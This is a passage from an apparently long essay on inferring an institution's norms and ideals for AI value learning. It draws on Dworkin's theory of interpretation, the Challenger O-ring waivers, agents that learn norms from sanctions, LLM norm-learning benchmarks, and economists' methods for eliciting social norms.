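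Weller and Barkett attribute the contrast between their two studies to the stability of the norms. They argue that the court applies a public doctrine, while the bank's policy included social judgments that the law has since rejected. Grömping's account suggests a simpler explanation. The models had probably been trained on many of the court's judgments or commentary on them, whereas it is hard for anyone to guess whether a particular stranger repaid a loan in 1974.

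### Written reasons and dissents

The convention requires the court to give reasons for its judgments, and any judge who disagrees may attach a separate opinion. Weller and Barkett's regression uses none of this reasoning, so it cannot distinguish two cases with the same 45 features, even if the court explained why they differed.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes the facts in a judgment as context that later readers can use. Its example is *Gertz v. Robert Welch*, in which the US Supreme Court made it easier for private individuals than for public figures to sue for defamation. The opinion describes Gertz's position in detail and explains which facts bear on whether he was a public figure. A learner given a table that recorded only "public figure: no" would have to guess what separates a public figure from a private individual.

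The credit data contain no such explanation. Real lenders record slightly more, since US law entitles rejected applicants to the principal reasons for the refusal. But these are often stock phrases such as "insufficient income", which don't specify how much income would have been enough, or why.

A dissent can preserve a standard that the institution is failing to apply. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that segregated railway passengers by race. Justice John Marshall Harlan alone dissented, writing that the constitution "is color-blind". In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the court unanimously ruled against segregated schools. A learner given only the outcome of *Plessy* would learn that segregation was lawful, but one given the whole judgment would also find Harlan's argument against it. Most dissents never become law, though, and one judge may be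 defending a standard that nobody else holds, so a dissent alone doesn't establish that the court shared the principle.

Judges' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges an appeal in a war-crimes case and varied the precedent and a legally irrelevant factor, how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and give little weight to the precedent, but their written reasons discussed precedent and policy, not the defendant's character. A model trained on those reasons would learn how judges think they should decide, which would help someone looking for an ideal but mislead someone trying to predict verdicts.

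Published judgments also cover only a selection of disputes. Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that most cases settle or otherwise end without a published judgment. The disputes that reach a published opinion are often those where the rule was unclear, so a model trained on them may get few examples of the court's routine work.

### Fit and justification

Regression and imitation both treat every past decision as evidence of the right policy. In *Natural Law Revisited*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1982) proposes a way of reading decisions that allows some of them to be wrong. He compares judges to novelists who take turns writing a book, where each new chapter should make the whole book as good as possible.

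Suppose a novelist receives the opening of *A Christmas Carol* and has to decide whether Scrooge is wicked by nature or corrupted by society. If the text rules out one reading, the novelist must choose the other. If both fit, the novelist picks the one that makes the better book. If the better reading clashes with a few passages, the novelist can treat those passages as mistakes, but has to ask whether the book is still better overall with the resulting inconsistencies.

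A judge likewise looks for principles that fit past decisions and justify them by showing them as coming as near as possible to a just legal system. Dworkin imagines courts that have consistently refused to let clients sue lawyers for negligence, though patients can sue doctors. A new judge finds a principle that would explain this, such as a lawyer's duty to the court, but thinks it is wrong. Accepting it would make the law consistent but preserve an injustice. She could instead class the whole line of cases as mistakes, but then past judges will have acted without principle, and the lawyer who loses today will be treated worse than those before him. Dworkin says she must decide which flaw is greater.

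David Brink gives a more schematic case in the American Philosophical Association's *APA Newsletter on Philosophy and Law* (2015). A court has made six decisions under a legal provision. One principle fits them better, while another is morally more acceptable. Suppose the first explains all six and the second only two. A statistical learner that expects the correct principle to match 95% of decisions would favour the first by 19 to 1 for each of the four decisions that only it explains, or about 130,000 to 1 overall. Dworkin's judge might still choose the second and call those four decisions mistakes. Brink suggests that the Supreme Court was in roughly this position before *Brown*, when the precedents favoured separate but comparable provision.

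Brink also complains that Dworkin never made clear how to weigh fit against justification. Dworkin sometimes treats them as equals and sometimes makes fit a threshold that an interpretation must pass before anyone compares its merits. In the 1982 essay the threshold is only a rule of thumb, and an interpretation that is far more just may pass with a looser fit. This flexibility makes the method hard to turn into an algorithm.

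Fit still limits which ideals an interpreter can attribute to an institution. Dworkin says that if courts have always decided for the makers of defective products, a judge cannot claim to find strong consumers' rights in their decisions, however much she believes in such rights. According to The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts*, he himself thought that equal citizenship requires a decent minimum of housing and medical care, but that US courts could not impose this requirement because it did not fit the constitutional system. By the same standard, an ideal that appears nowhere in an institution's rules, decisions or arguments is not that institution's ideal. Prompt care would count as an ideal of the Phoenix veterans' hospital, since the rules and some of the staff supported it.

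Dworkin's approach extends beyond courts, but not to every institution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretivist Theories of Law* uses courtesy to explain his two conditions: people must believe that the practice has a point, and they must treat what it requires as depending on that point. Even a settled custom can then be a mistake if it fails to serve the value that justifies the practice. If people instead regard custom itself as the standard, no settled part of it can be wrong. A practice may also lack a worthwhile point, even if its members believe it has one.

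A bank is a harder case than a hospital. If its purpose is to lend to people who will repay, and sex helps to predict repayment, then considering an applicant's sex fits that purpose, and nothing in the loan files shows that it is a mistake. A reader would have to bring in discrimination law to see it as one. Dworkin allows this because he thinks a judge should always be ready to test a local interpretation against the rest of the legal system. A developer therefore may not be able to interpret the bank from its own archive alone.

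### Whose values justify the decisions

Justification depends on what the interpreter thinks is just. Dworkin describes two judges who read the same road-accident cases. One thinks that pedestrians shouldn't walk where drivers usually speed, and the other thinks that pedestrians may expect drivers to obey the law. The judges could therefore find different principles in the same record. A critic may conclude that each interpreter will have a different best interpretation. The danger with an AI system is that it will present its developer's values, or values it absorbed from the internet, as the hospital's.

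Dworkin accepts that interpretation inevitably draws on the interpreter's political convictions. When a critic accused him of passing off his politics as impartial reflection, he replied that he had steadily insisted that interpretation depends on such convictions. But he denies that all interpretations are therefore equally good. Sceptics assume that a claim can be true only if one could prove it to every rational person, and nobody can prove that assumption either. A judge who thinks that values are subjective still has to decide the case, and her scepticism gives her no reason to prefer one reading to another.

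He adds that the rival theory has the same problem. If judges apply clear rules where they exist and otherwise make whatever new rule would be best for the future, then in hard cases they will rely on their convictions about the future rather than about the past.

This is a good defence of judges, who cannot refuse to decide, but a weaker one for a value learner. Brink notes that US federal judges need the Senate's approval, that higher courts decide in groups, and that new judges gradually replace old ones. These arrangements limit the influence of any one person's convictions, whereas an AI system used in thousands of hospitals would apply the same convictions in all of them. Dworkin's method also deliberately combines what an institution is committed to with what it ought to be committed to. A developer who needs to distinguish the two, for instance to tell a hospital that its ideals are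 worse than it thinks, would have to report the results for fit and justification separately.

### Could a model interpret in this way?

Caputo compares Dworkin's two steps with Constitutional AI, a method in which one model ranks another's answers against a written list of principles, and the second model is then trained to give more answers like the preferred ones. He likens general training on text to fit, and the ranking to justification. He notes that the comparison is imperfect, because Dworkin rejects a principle that matches the precedents but expresses no idea of justice, while a model in general training learns whatever patterns the text contains. The principles used for ranking also come from the developer, so the justifying values need not be the institution's.

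Fine-tuning a model on past decisions would be a poor substitute because, as with the dispatchers, it treats every decision as correct. A developer could instead have a model read the judgments, propose several principles, list the decisions that would be mistakes under each, and argue for one of the principles. The institution's members could then dispute a particular entry on the list, which they cannot do with a change in a model's weights.

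Existing experiments show that models follow stated law well, which is a different skill from learning a court's ideals from its judgments. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. A driver had injured his passenger, and her damages for pain and similar harm came to $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. In a Wyoming court, a fixed rule required the law of the state where the accident happened. In a South Dakota court, a looser standard required the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both people lived.

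GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. In the earlier war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o had also followed precedent, as law students did, and it did not behave like federal judges even when Posner and Saran asked it to. These models had evidently learned the official account of judging better than they had learned what judges do.

Posner and Saran ask whether developers should train models on formal law or on the "law in action", since judges who depart from a rule may be pursuing justice. Some of the judges in South Dakota may have been using the discretion that the standard gave them. But with two possible answers, 52% is close to chance, and the judges did not favour the more sympathetic party either. Their choices show little sign of a shared ideal that a model could have learned. GPT-5's perfect score doesn't show that it can interpret, because no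 one asked it whether the rule itself was a mistake.

A controlled test of interpretation could use the same design. The tester would invent an institution, write its past decisions, and vary details that should not matter, such as a litigant's occupation. If the model then listed different decisions as mistakes, it would not be applying a principle. The tester could also write a long, consistent record in favour of manufacturers. A model whose interpretation fits that record should conclude that the institution rejects strong consumers' rights. A model that finds such rights there is reading its own values into the record.

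The tester could check how much a result depends on the interpreter by repeating the exercise with models instructed to hold different political views. If a libertarian version and an egalitarian one both call the same decision a mistake, the institution has more reason to reconsider it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures disagreement between model judges by entropy, which is zero when they all agree and highest when they split evenly. It also tests whether guidance modelled on courts' rules of interpretation reduces the disagreement. Agreement is limited evidence, however, because models trained on similar text may share an error.

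A developer could also test a model by giving it only the decisions a court made before reversing itself, then checking whether it picks out the ones the court later abandoned. The model will probably know the outcome of famous cases from its training, so the test needs unpublished records or a model trained only on text from before the reversal. A reversal also doesn't prove that the earlier decision was wrong. When the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 and ended the constitutional right to abortion, the justices disagreed about which of the two decisions was wrong.

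## The space shuttle's waived launch rules: exceptions and penalties as evidence of a standard

When part of the space shuttle did not meet a safety requirement, NASA managers could still approve the flight, but someone had to sign a waiver identifying the requirement, much as a court has to identify a precedent it overrules. An archive of waivers can therefore preserve a standard that nobody follows any more and show when people stopped following it.

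The best-known waivers concern the shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, traced the joint's history to its design in the 1970s.

### A requirement for a backup

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup in case the first failed. A programme requirement of 30 June 1977 made such backups compulsory. Systems had to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the crew could still end the mission successfully after one failure. The requirement exempted the main structure, the heat shield and pressure vessels. Flights that relied on these exemptions needed no waiver, so a learner could not identify them from the waiver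 records.

Tests in 1977 showed the joint opening under pressure, although its manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had expected it to close. The opening could leave the second ring unable to seal. NASA still classified the joint as having a backup until December 1982, when managers at its Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme, accepted that the second ring might not work. The joint now broke the 1977 requirement, which Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, waived on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two NASA managers linked the waiver to that launch in interviews, but Weeks denied any connection.

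Some of those involved did not think they were giving up the backup. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle programme's manager, testified that he expected the second ring to work unless the parts fitted unusually badly. The waiver is good evidence that NASA required a backup, but weak evidence that managers knew they were flying without one.

### Six waivers in a row

The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the rings. Inspectors found ring damage after the second shuttle flight, and such damage became common from 1984.

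| Flight | What inspectors found | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a first ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody reported it at the main review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Managers accepted it, because they calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and a ring had sealed in tests with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed the first ring in several joints after the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but... acceptable" |
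| April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was eroded too | Marshall imposed a launch constraint in July |

According to a 1980 Marshall letter, a launch constraint applied until staff had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude it would not occur on the flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, imposed this constraint and then waived it for six consecutive flights. Five of the six came back with heat marks or erosion on their O-rings.

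Mulloy told the Commission that the constraint required managers to show, before each flight, that the latest damage was within what they had already seen and tested. This was a weaker test than the one in the letter, which was whether the damage would happen again. A learner that inferred the standard from Mulloy's waivers would learn the weaker test.

The waivers were also hard to find. The Commission found no mention of the waivers or the constraint in any briefing for the preflight reviews, and senior managers apparently did not know the constraint existed. In December 1985 Marshall wanted to clear long-open problems. Thiokol's Brian Russell asked for the O-ring problem to be closed while he was still working on a repair, and later explained, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy called an error. Challenger took off five days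 later without a recorded waiver. Staff had in any case entered the constraint only against the nozzle joint, and Challenger's leak came from a joint between segments.

A developer who collected only waivers could repeat a mistake that NASA's managers made the night before the Challenger launch. Thiokol engineers were worried about the forecast cold, so the managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged O-rings. They saw no pattern, because damage had occurred between 53 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included. O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of 20 at 66 degrees or above. An AI system likewise needs cases in which nobody asked for a waiver to learn what leads people to ask for one.

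### How exceptions became normal

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which each lucky escape made the next risk seem smaller. The sociologist Diane Vaughan also began by assuming misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls discovering in the thirteenth month of her research that actions the Commission had called violations complied with NASA's rules. Commission members took "waive" to mean "ignore", but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that followed an extra engineering review. Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), concludes that the disaster was a mistake and not misconduct.

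Vaughan describes a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found damage and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, decided the risk was acceptable and let the shuttle fly. When it returned safely, the damage they had accepted became the precedent for the next decision. They compared each new case with the last exception instead of the original design, so the limit on acceptable damage could move a long way without anyone deciding to move it.

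The cycle continued because engineers were used to trading safety against cost and schedule, and because the reviews that might have stopped them received ever shorter summaries. In February 1985, the top review received a one-page summary of an 18-page analysis of O-ring damage, and the summary left out the warning about cold.

Waivers are weaker evidence of a standard when they are routine. A waiver is most informative when the people signing it feel they are doing something unusual. If every flight needs one, a model trained on the archive may learn that signing a waiver is just a step in launching a shuttle. Alarming language can become routine in the same way. Vaughan found "acceptable risk" in documents on many parts of the shuttle, because NASA's procedure required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable. "Catastrophe" was an official category covering the failure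 of more than 700 parts. A language model could easily mistake "acceptable risk" for recklessness and "catastrophe" for alarm.

But some engineers never got used to the damage. In July 1985 Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a memo with "HELP!" Vaughan argues that Boisjoly's use of "catastrophe" was routine and that he still considered the boosters an acceptable risk. That may explain why he chose the word, but it doesn't explain why he said he was afraid. Ebeling testified that he had wanted Thiokol to stop shipping motors, but had not told "the right people". The old standard therefore still appeared in some engineers' memos and conversations after the waivers had become routine.

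NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. Vaughan notes that NASA had long misread warnings about foam, as it had with O-ring erosion. Days after the accident, the programme manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it." To catch this kind of drift, a developer should compare each exception with the original rule and check whether reviews of the same defect get shorter while the defect gets worse.

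### Penalties, apologies and concealment

Few institutions issue formal waivers, but people's reactions to a breach can also reveal a standard. Some reactions, such as employee complaints and judicial dissents, come from people who object to what others did. Others come from the person who broke the rule or from someone with the power to punish.

| Trace | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
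| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | Someone in authority regards the act as a breach | A manager wanted to get rid of the employee |
| Appeal | The parties disagree about what the rule covers | The employee is trying any argument that might work |
| Incident report | The writer thinks events should have gone differently | The form is compulsory |
| Apology | The person accepts that the standard applies to them | Politeness or legal advice |
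| Concealment | The person expects somebody to object | Fear of unfair treatment, or hope of gain |

Appeals can show how a standard ranks against others. Suppose a hospital suspends a nurse for leaving her ward, and she appeals, arguing that she left to help a patient next door who had stopped breathing. If the panel clears her, its decision shows that an emergency outweighs the rule against leaving, which a list of suspensions would not show.

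Concealment can be more informative than the breach itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. A learner wants to know whether the nurses on a busy ward hold the norm that they should check a patient's identity before giving a drug. It starts with even odds. Because the ward is short of staff, a nurse skips the check on a given shift with probability 0.8 if the norm is held and 0.9 if it is not. With even starting odds, Bayes' rule reduces to:

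belief that the norm is held = probability of the evidence if held ÷ (probability if held + probability if not held)

| What the learner observes | Probability if held | Probability if not held | Belief afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A breach, with no information about hiding | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A breach that the nurse hid | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| A breach that the nurse did not hide | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
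| No breach | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

The breach alone hardly changes the learner's belief, because overworked nurses would probably skip the check whether or not the norm is held. But they are 12 times as likely to hide the breach if the norm is held, so a hidden breach is better evidence for the norm than a completed check.

NASA's engineers did not hide their exceptions, but a signed waiver should not be treated like the open breach in the table. A waiver shows that the rule existed, but it may not show whether anyone still cares about it. If procedure makes engineers sign whether or not they care, the signature is equally likely in both cases and the learner's belief stays at 0.5.

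People also hide things out of fear or for advantage. If the hospital fires nurses who skip the check, they might hide a breach with probability 0.4 even if they think the check is pointless, and the learner's belief would then rise only to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60. It helps to know whom they are hiding it from. A nurse who hides a skipped check from her colleagues probably expects them to disapprove, while one who hides it only from inspectors shows what she thinks inspectors want. At the Phoenix veterans' hospital, some schedulers had learned from others how to enter false dates, so they probably expected more trouble from headquarters than from their colleagues.

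A second hidden breach would raise the belief from 0.92 to 0.99 only if the two breaches were independent. If the same supervisor told both nurses to falsify the form, the second breach adds little evidence. In Atlanta, where teachers altered answer sheets together, counting each sheet separately would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Machines that learn norms from sanctions

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, argues that people who want to understand a group's norms should try to predict what its members punish. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she criticises taking an AI system's values from documents or individual preferences, because groups rely on institutions to settle what is acceptable. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that people can maintain a norm merely by hearing, for instance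 through gossip, that others were punished for breaking it.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn in this way. In one game, the agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so all the agents gain by agreeing on one, but half prefer red and half prefer green. Agents can punish one another with a beam, and everyone can see who punished whom and in what situation. Each agent trains a classifier to predict what the group would punish. The agent receives a reward for punishing when the classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it does not.

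Groups with these classifiers agreed on a colour more often and earned more in total, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishments. But some settled on blue, which no agent preferred. The method identifies what a group enforces, whether or not that benefits anyone. In this design, an act counts as a breach only if the group has punished similar acts. A learner built on the same principle would treat NASA's backup requirement as lapsed once managers stopped delaying flights because of it.

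A learner can also infer rules without seeing anyone punished. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) gave a learner 68 possible rules and had it assume that everyone in its simulated community followed the same ones. When an agent gave up something it wanted, such as apples on someone else's land, the learner became more confident in a rule that would explain the sacrifice. It predicted behaviour with the noisy-rationality formula and used Bayes' theorem to update its belief in each rule.

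After 300 steps of watching three agents who followed five rules, the learner had found 83% of the real rules on average. Earlier methods needed millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it had adopted were real. Of the rest, some were near-duplicates of real rules and others came from coincidence. For example, the cleaners never let the river get more than 55% polluted, so the learner sometimes concluded that nobody may move when it is that dirty.

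The learner also missed a real obligation. Farmers had to pay the agent who cleaned the river, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. The learner's average confidence in this rule was only 0.4, because it often treated the failures as evidence that no rule existed. It could make the same mistake about a hospital that falls short of its standards because it is understaffed. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan recommend that future learners distinguish failing to meet a norm from not having one. An apology or an incident report could help a learner tell the two apart, but their agents produced neither.

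Language models have far more background knowledge, so Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested them on 50 arbitrary norms they could not already know. The model enters a simulated café, shop or similar place as a newcomer and spends 200 steps there, where a red X marks anyone who breaks the hidden norm. It must then complete new tasks in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. The best model finished the task without breaking the norm in 55.3% of tests. Models sometimes corrected themselves after their own penalties, but they learned little from other agents' penalties or good behaviour, and further training barely improved this.

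That is a serious weakness for a system that learns from an archive, where every penalty fell on someone else. But real disciplinary files are more informative than a red X, because they often record what the person did wrong. Real norms also usually serve a purpose that a model can recognise.

Disapproval is often less explicit than a formal penalty. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put six models into simulated group chats with unstated norms, such as answering bad news with dark jokes instead of sympathy. After the group showed disapproval, the models apologised or changed their behaviour in 57.6% to 84.3% of cases. They did so more often after a direct rebuke (80.4%) than after mockery (61.4%). An apology may only reflect a chatbot's trained politeness, but the two strongest models also made fewer repeat breaches after seeing more examples of the norm, so they learned something from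 others' behaviour. The results may differ from NormGym's because chat customs are more familiar than NormGym's invented rules.

A model also needs to separate knowing a norm from enforcing it. *Reading the Room* (2026) prompts a newcomer model to judge separately what each group member believes the norm is and how strongly that member enforces it. Applied to Thiokol's memos, this approach might have identified Ebeling as someone who held a standard but could not enforce it.

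### Selective penalties and missing ones

Institutions do not punish every breach equally. Suppose a firm issues 200 reprimands for lateness and two for falsifying records. A learner that counts reprimands will conclude that the firm cares most about punctuality. But the firm might have punished 2% of late arrivals and 50% of known falsifications. To calculate those rates, the learner needs the number of breaches managers knew about, and disciplinary files rarely include the ones they let pass. If managers punish nurses but excuse surgeons for the same act, the learner must also decide whether the norm exempts surgeons or the managers are failing to apply it.

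Investigations after a disaster are selective too. Vaughan points out that 15 working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of Challenger's launch, but the Commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed the launch. A model trained on the hearings would overestimate the share of engineers who had objected.

A lack of penalties is ambiguous, because people may have forgotten the norm or may be keeping it perfectly. Vinitsky and colleagues ran into this problem in a second game, where agents had to clean up pollution. Cooperation rose and then collapsed unless the researchers stopped training the classifier partway through. One possible reason is that once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the classifier got no new examples of it and stopped predicting that the group would disapprove, so the behaviour could return.

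Some methods detect prohibitions without relying on enforcement. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys several, including one that uses past compliance to estimate how likely an act is to be forbidden. These methods work only if some people still comply, so they cannot recover a norm that everyone has dropped. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's simulations, new agents gradually replaced old ones and learned by watching them. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the community's obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to only one role, so newcomers had few examples to learn from.

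Older records may be the only evidence left of such a norm. A learner that had only the papers for Challenger's last flight would find no launch constraint or waiver for the O-rings. If it also had the earlier papers, it could find the July 1985 constraint, six waivers and a closure, but no redesign of the joint.

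## Asking members and the people served what the norms are

NASA's procedures required managers to sign for their exceptions, which left a written record of the shuttle's old standard. Staff learn many other norms from one another and rarely write them down, so a developer has to ask people about them. What the developer learns depends heavily on how the question is worded. A nurse may say that she skips a check, that most of her colleagues skip it too, and that all of them ought to do it.

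### What people do, expect and approve of

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains how such answers can differ. A personal norm is someone's own view of what one should do, while a social norm also depends on what people expect of one another. On her account, a rule is a social norm if enough members of a group know that it applies and prefer to follow it as long as they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others think they should follow it (a normative expectation).

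Bicchieri imagines a culture where many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribes, but bribery is widespread and tolerated. We could not infer whether someone there would bribe an official from knowing that he condemns corruption, or whether he approves of bribery from watching him pay. We also can't distinguish norms from habits by observing conduct alone. Most people brush their teeth, for example, but they would do so whatever others did.

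The table applies these distinctions to a scheduler at the Phoenix veterans' hospital, with invented answers.

| Question | What it measures | Possible answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What date do you enter? | Behaviour | The next free slot |
| What do most of your colleagues enter? | Empirical expectation | The next free slot |
| What do most of your colleagues think you should enter? | Normative expectation | Whatever meets the target |
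| What do you think schedulers should enter? | Personal norm | The date the patient asks for |

Only the last answer points to the ideal of prompt care. One scheduler's opinion alone is not the hospital's ideal, but if most of her colleagues would privately say the same, the hospital has a widely held standard that doesn't show in how its staff act or gossip.

### Paying people to match one another's answers

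People may give flattering answers when a researcher asks what they approve of. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber instead described a situation to 199 participants and asked them to rate how socially appropriate each possible action was. The researchers then picked one action at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone who had given it the most common rating in their session. Participants therefore did best by guessing how others would answer, and a norm they all recognised was an obvious basis for that guess.

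The situations were two versions of the dictator game, in which one person divides $10 with a stranger. In the standard version, the divider starts with all the money and may give some away. In the other, each person starts with $5 and the divider may give or take. Both versions allow the same final divisions. Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate).

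| Stranger ends up with | Average rating when the divider starts with $10 | Average rating when each starts with $5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

So taking $3 from someone seemed worse than giving them only $2 of one's own money, though the result is the same. A separate group of 106 people then actually played the game. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% split the money equally in the standard version and 37% in the version with taking.

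Krupka and Weber estimated how much the players cared about money and about the norm by giving each action a value:

value = 0.656 × dollars kept + 1.858 × appropriateness rating

The probability of each choice follows the same formula as noisy rationality. In the standard game, keeping everything instead of splitting equally gains 0.656 × 5 = 3.28 units from money and loses 1.858 × (0.87 + 0.80) = 3.10 units from the norm, so keeping everything should be slightly more common. In the game where keeping everything means taking, the loss rises to 1.858 × (0.93 + 0.90) = 3.40 units, so the equal split should be slightly more common. In the experiment, 16 players kept everything and 8 split equally in the standard game, while 16 kept everything and 18 split equally in the taking game.

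Treatment records from the crowded ward were not enough to separate the staff's values from the pressure on them. In this experiment, the researchers set the money themselves and measured the norm by asking other people, so they needed the players' choices only to estimate how much weight players gave to money and to the norm. A hospital cannot list the pressures on its staff as precisely, but the experiment shows how much a separate measure of the norm helps.

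The participants also rated a version in which the divider could leave with $10 before the stranger learned there was anything to share. They rated leaving −0.07 on average, a far milder judgment than the −0.80 they gave to openly keeping $10. Putting a patient's request in a drawer at Phoenix may likewise have felt less wrong than refusing the patient an appointment.

The method measures what people think the group accepts, whether or not anyone agrees with it. If every nurse privately objects to early discharge but thinks her colleagues accept it, each will earn more by rating it appropriate. Görges and Nosenzo (2020), in *Measuring Social Norms in Economics*, name this as a drawback. They also describe an experiment that printed an oversized smiley beside one of the ratings to tempt participants to coordinate on that rating instead of the norm. The smiley made little difference where a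 clear norm existed, but it distorted the ratings where none did. Ratings of a norm that is fading from an institution may be open to the same distortion.

König-Kersting (2025), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, tested the method on more than 1,200 people online and got similar ratings however prominently the instructions mentioned the payment for matching.

### Financial advisers and their managers

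In *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Norms and Normative Expectations*, Burks and Krupka (2011) ran the matching game at a large US financial firm. They recruited 45 advisers and nine corporate leaders and varied whose answers each person had to match.

| | Tries to match an adviser | Tries to match a leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser answers | The norm among advisers | What advisers think leaders expect |
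| Leader answers | What leaders think the advisers' norm is | What leaders expect of advisers |

Everyone also gave their own opinion, without payment. A small group from the firm had beforehand ranked the possible actions according to company ethics policy, so the researchers could compare the stated policy with the views of leaders and advisers.

In one story, an adviser, David, tells his colleague Tanya that two clients forgot to initial a page of a $400,000 investment agreement. The clients were about to go on holiday, so he initialled it for them. Company policy required Tanya to report him. The leaders regarded every response short of reporting as very inappropriate. Advisers agreed that Tanya should report David, but judged alternatives such as warning him less harshly. Between 31% and 38% of advisers called these alternatives very inappropriate, and about a fifth called them somewhat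 appropriate.

The advisers knew what their leaders expected, and the leaders had a fairly accurate idea of the advisers' norm. Burks and Krupka conclude that the two groups disagreed about ethics, probably because advisers felt loyal to their peers. In another story, a client insists on an investment that is too risky for his goals. The groups again differed over some responses, but the advisers thought they agreed with their leaders, which suggests that the leaders had explained their expectations badly.

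A model trained on the firm's files could learn that advisers seldom report one another, but the files would look much the same whether staff misunderstood the policy or disagreed with it. The difference matters to a developer because staff who misunderstand a policy may still share its purpose, while staff who disagree with it may be defending an ideal of their own. The results come from only nine leaders at one firm, so they are weak evidence about finance in general.

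Burks and Krupka also gave participants a chance to earn $100 more by lying to a stranger. Advisers whose opinions differed from the firm's norms, especially from their peers' norms, were less satisfied with their jobs and somewhat more willing to lie. Employees who privately dissent are therefore not always the most principled.

### Standards that people wrongly think they hold alone

In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked Princeton students how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student felt. On a scale from 1 to 11, students rated their own comfort at about 5.3 and the average student's at about 7.0. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately doubt a norm and wrongly believe that the others accept it.

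Some students may have understated their comfort to look responsible. But private discomfort can easily stay hidden, because students see one another drinking at parties and seldom hear anyone object. Like the students, a model trained on what people do and say at those parties would learn the drinking norm but miss the discomfort.

Such a private standard may not last. When Prentice and Miller followed students through a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards what they mistakenly took to be the norm, while the women's did not. A hospital that wants to know what its new staff think of a routine should therefore ask them early.

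Schroeder and Prentice (1998) held discussions with first-year students for *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*. Some groups learned how students misjudge one another's views, and others discussed how individuals make decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, students in the first groups reported drinking less than those in the other groups. This suggests that these misjudgments had helped to sustain the drinking, though the drinking was self-reported.

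The misjudgment can be much larger. Görges and Nosenzo describe a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues of young married men in Saudi Arabia, where women typically needed a male guardian's permission to work outside the home. Nearly 90% of the men thought it appropriate for women to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many other men agreed. Anyone who inferred the men's values from women's employment would have got them badly wrong. When the researchers told some of the men the true level of support, those men became more willing to help their wives look for work. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

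To find such gaps, researchers have to measure people's own opinions separately from their beliefs about what others think. Charness, Dimant and colleagues (2025) describe a two-step method for this in *Experimental methods*. People first say what they think someone should do, and then earn money for correctly guessing how many others gave the same answer. Suppose 80 of 100 nurses say that a patient should stay until stable, but the typical nurse guesses that only 30 would say so. From the matching game, researchers would conclude that the ward accepts early discharge. The two-step method would show that most nurses reject it and do not know that their colleagues do too.

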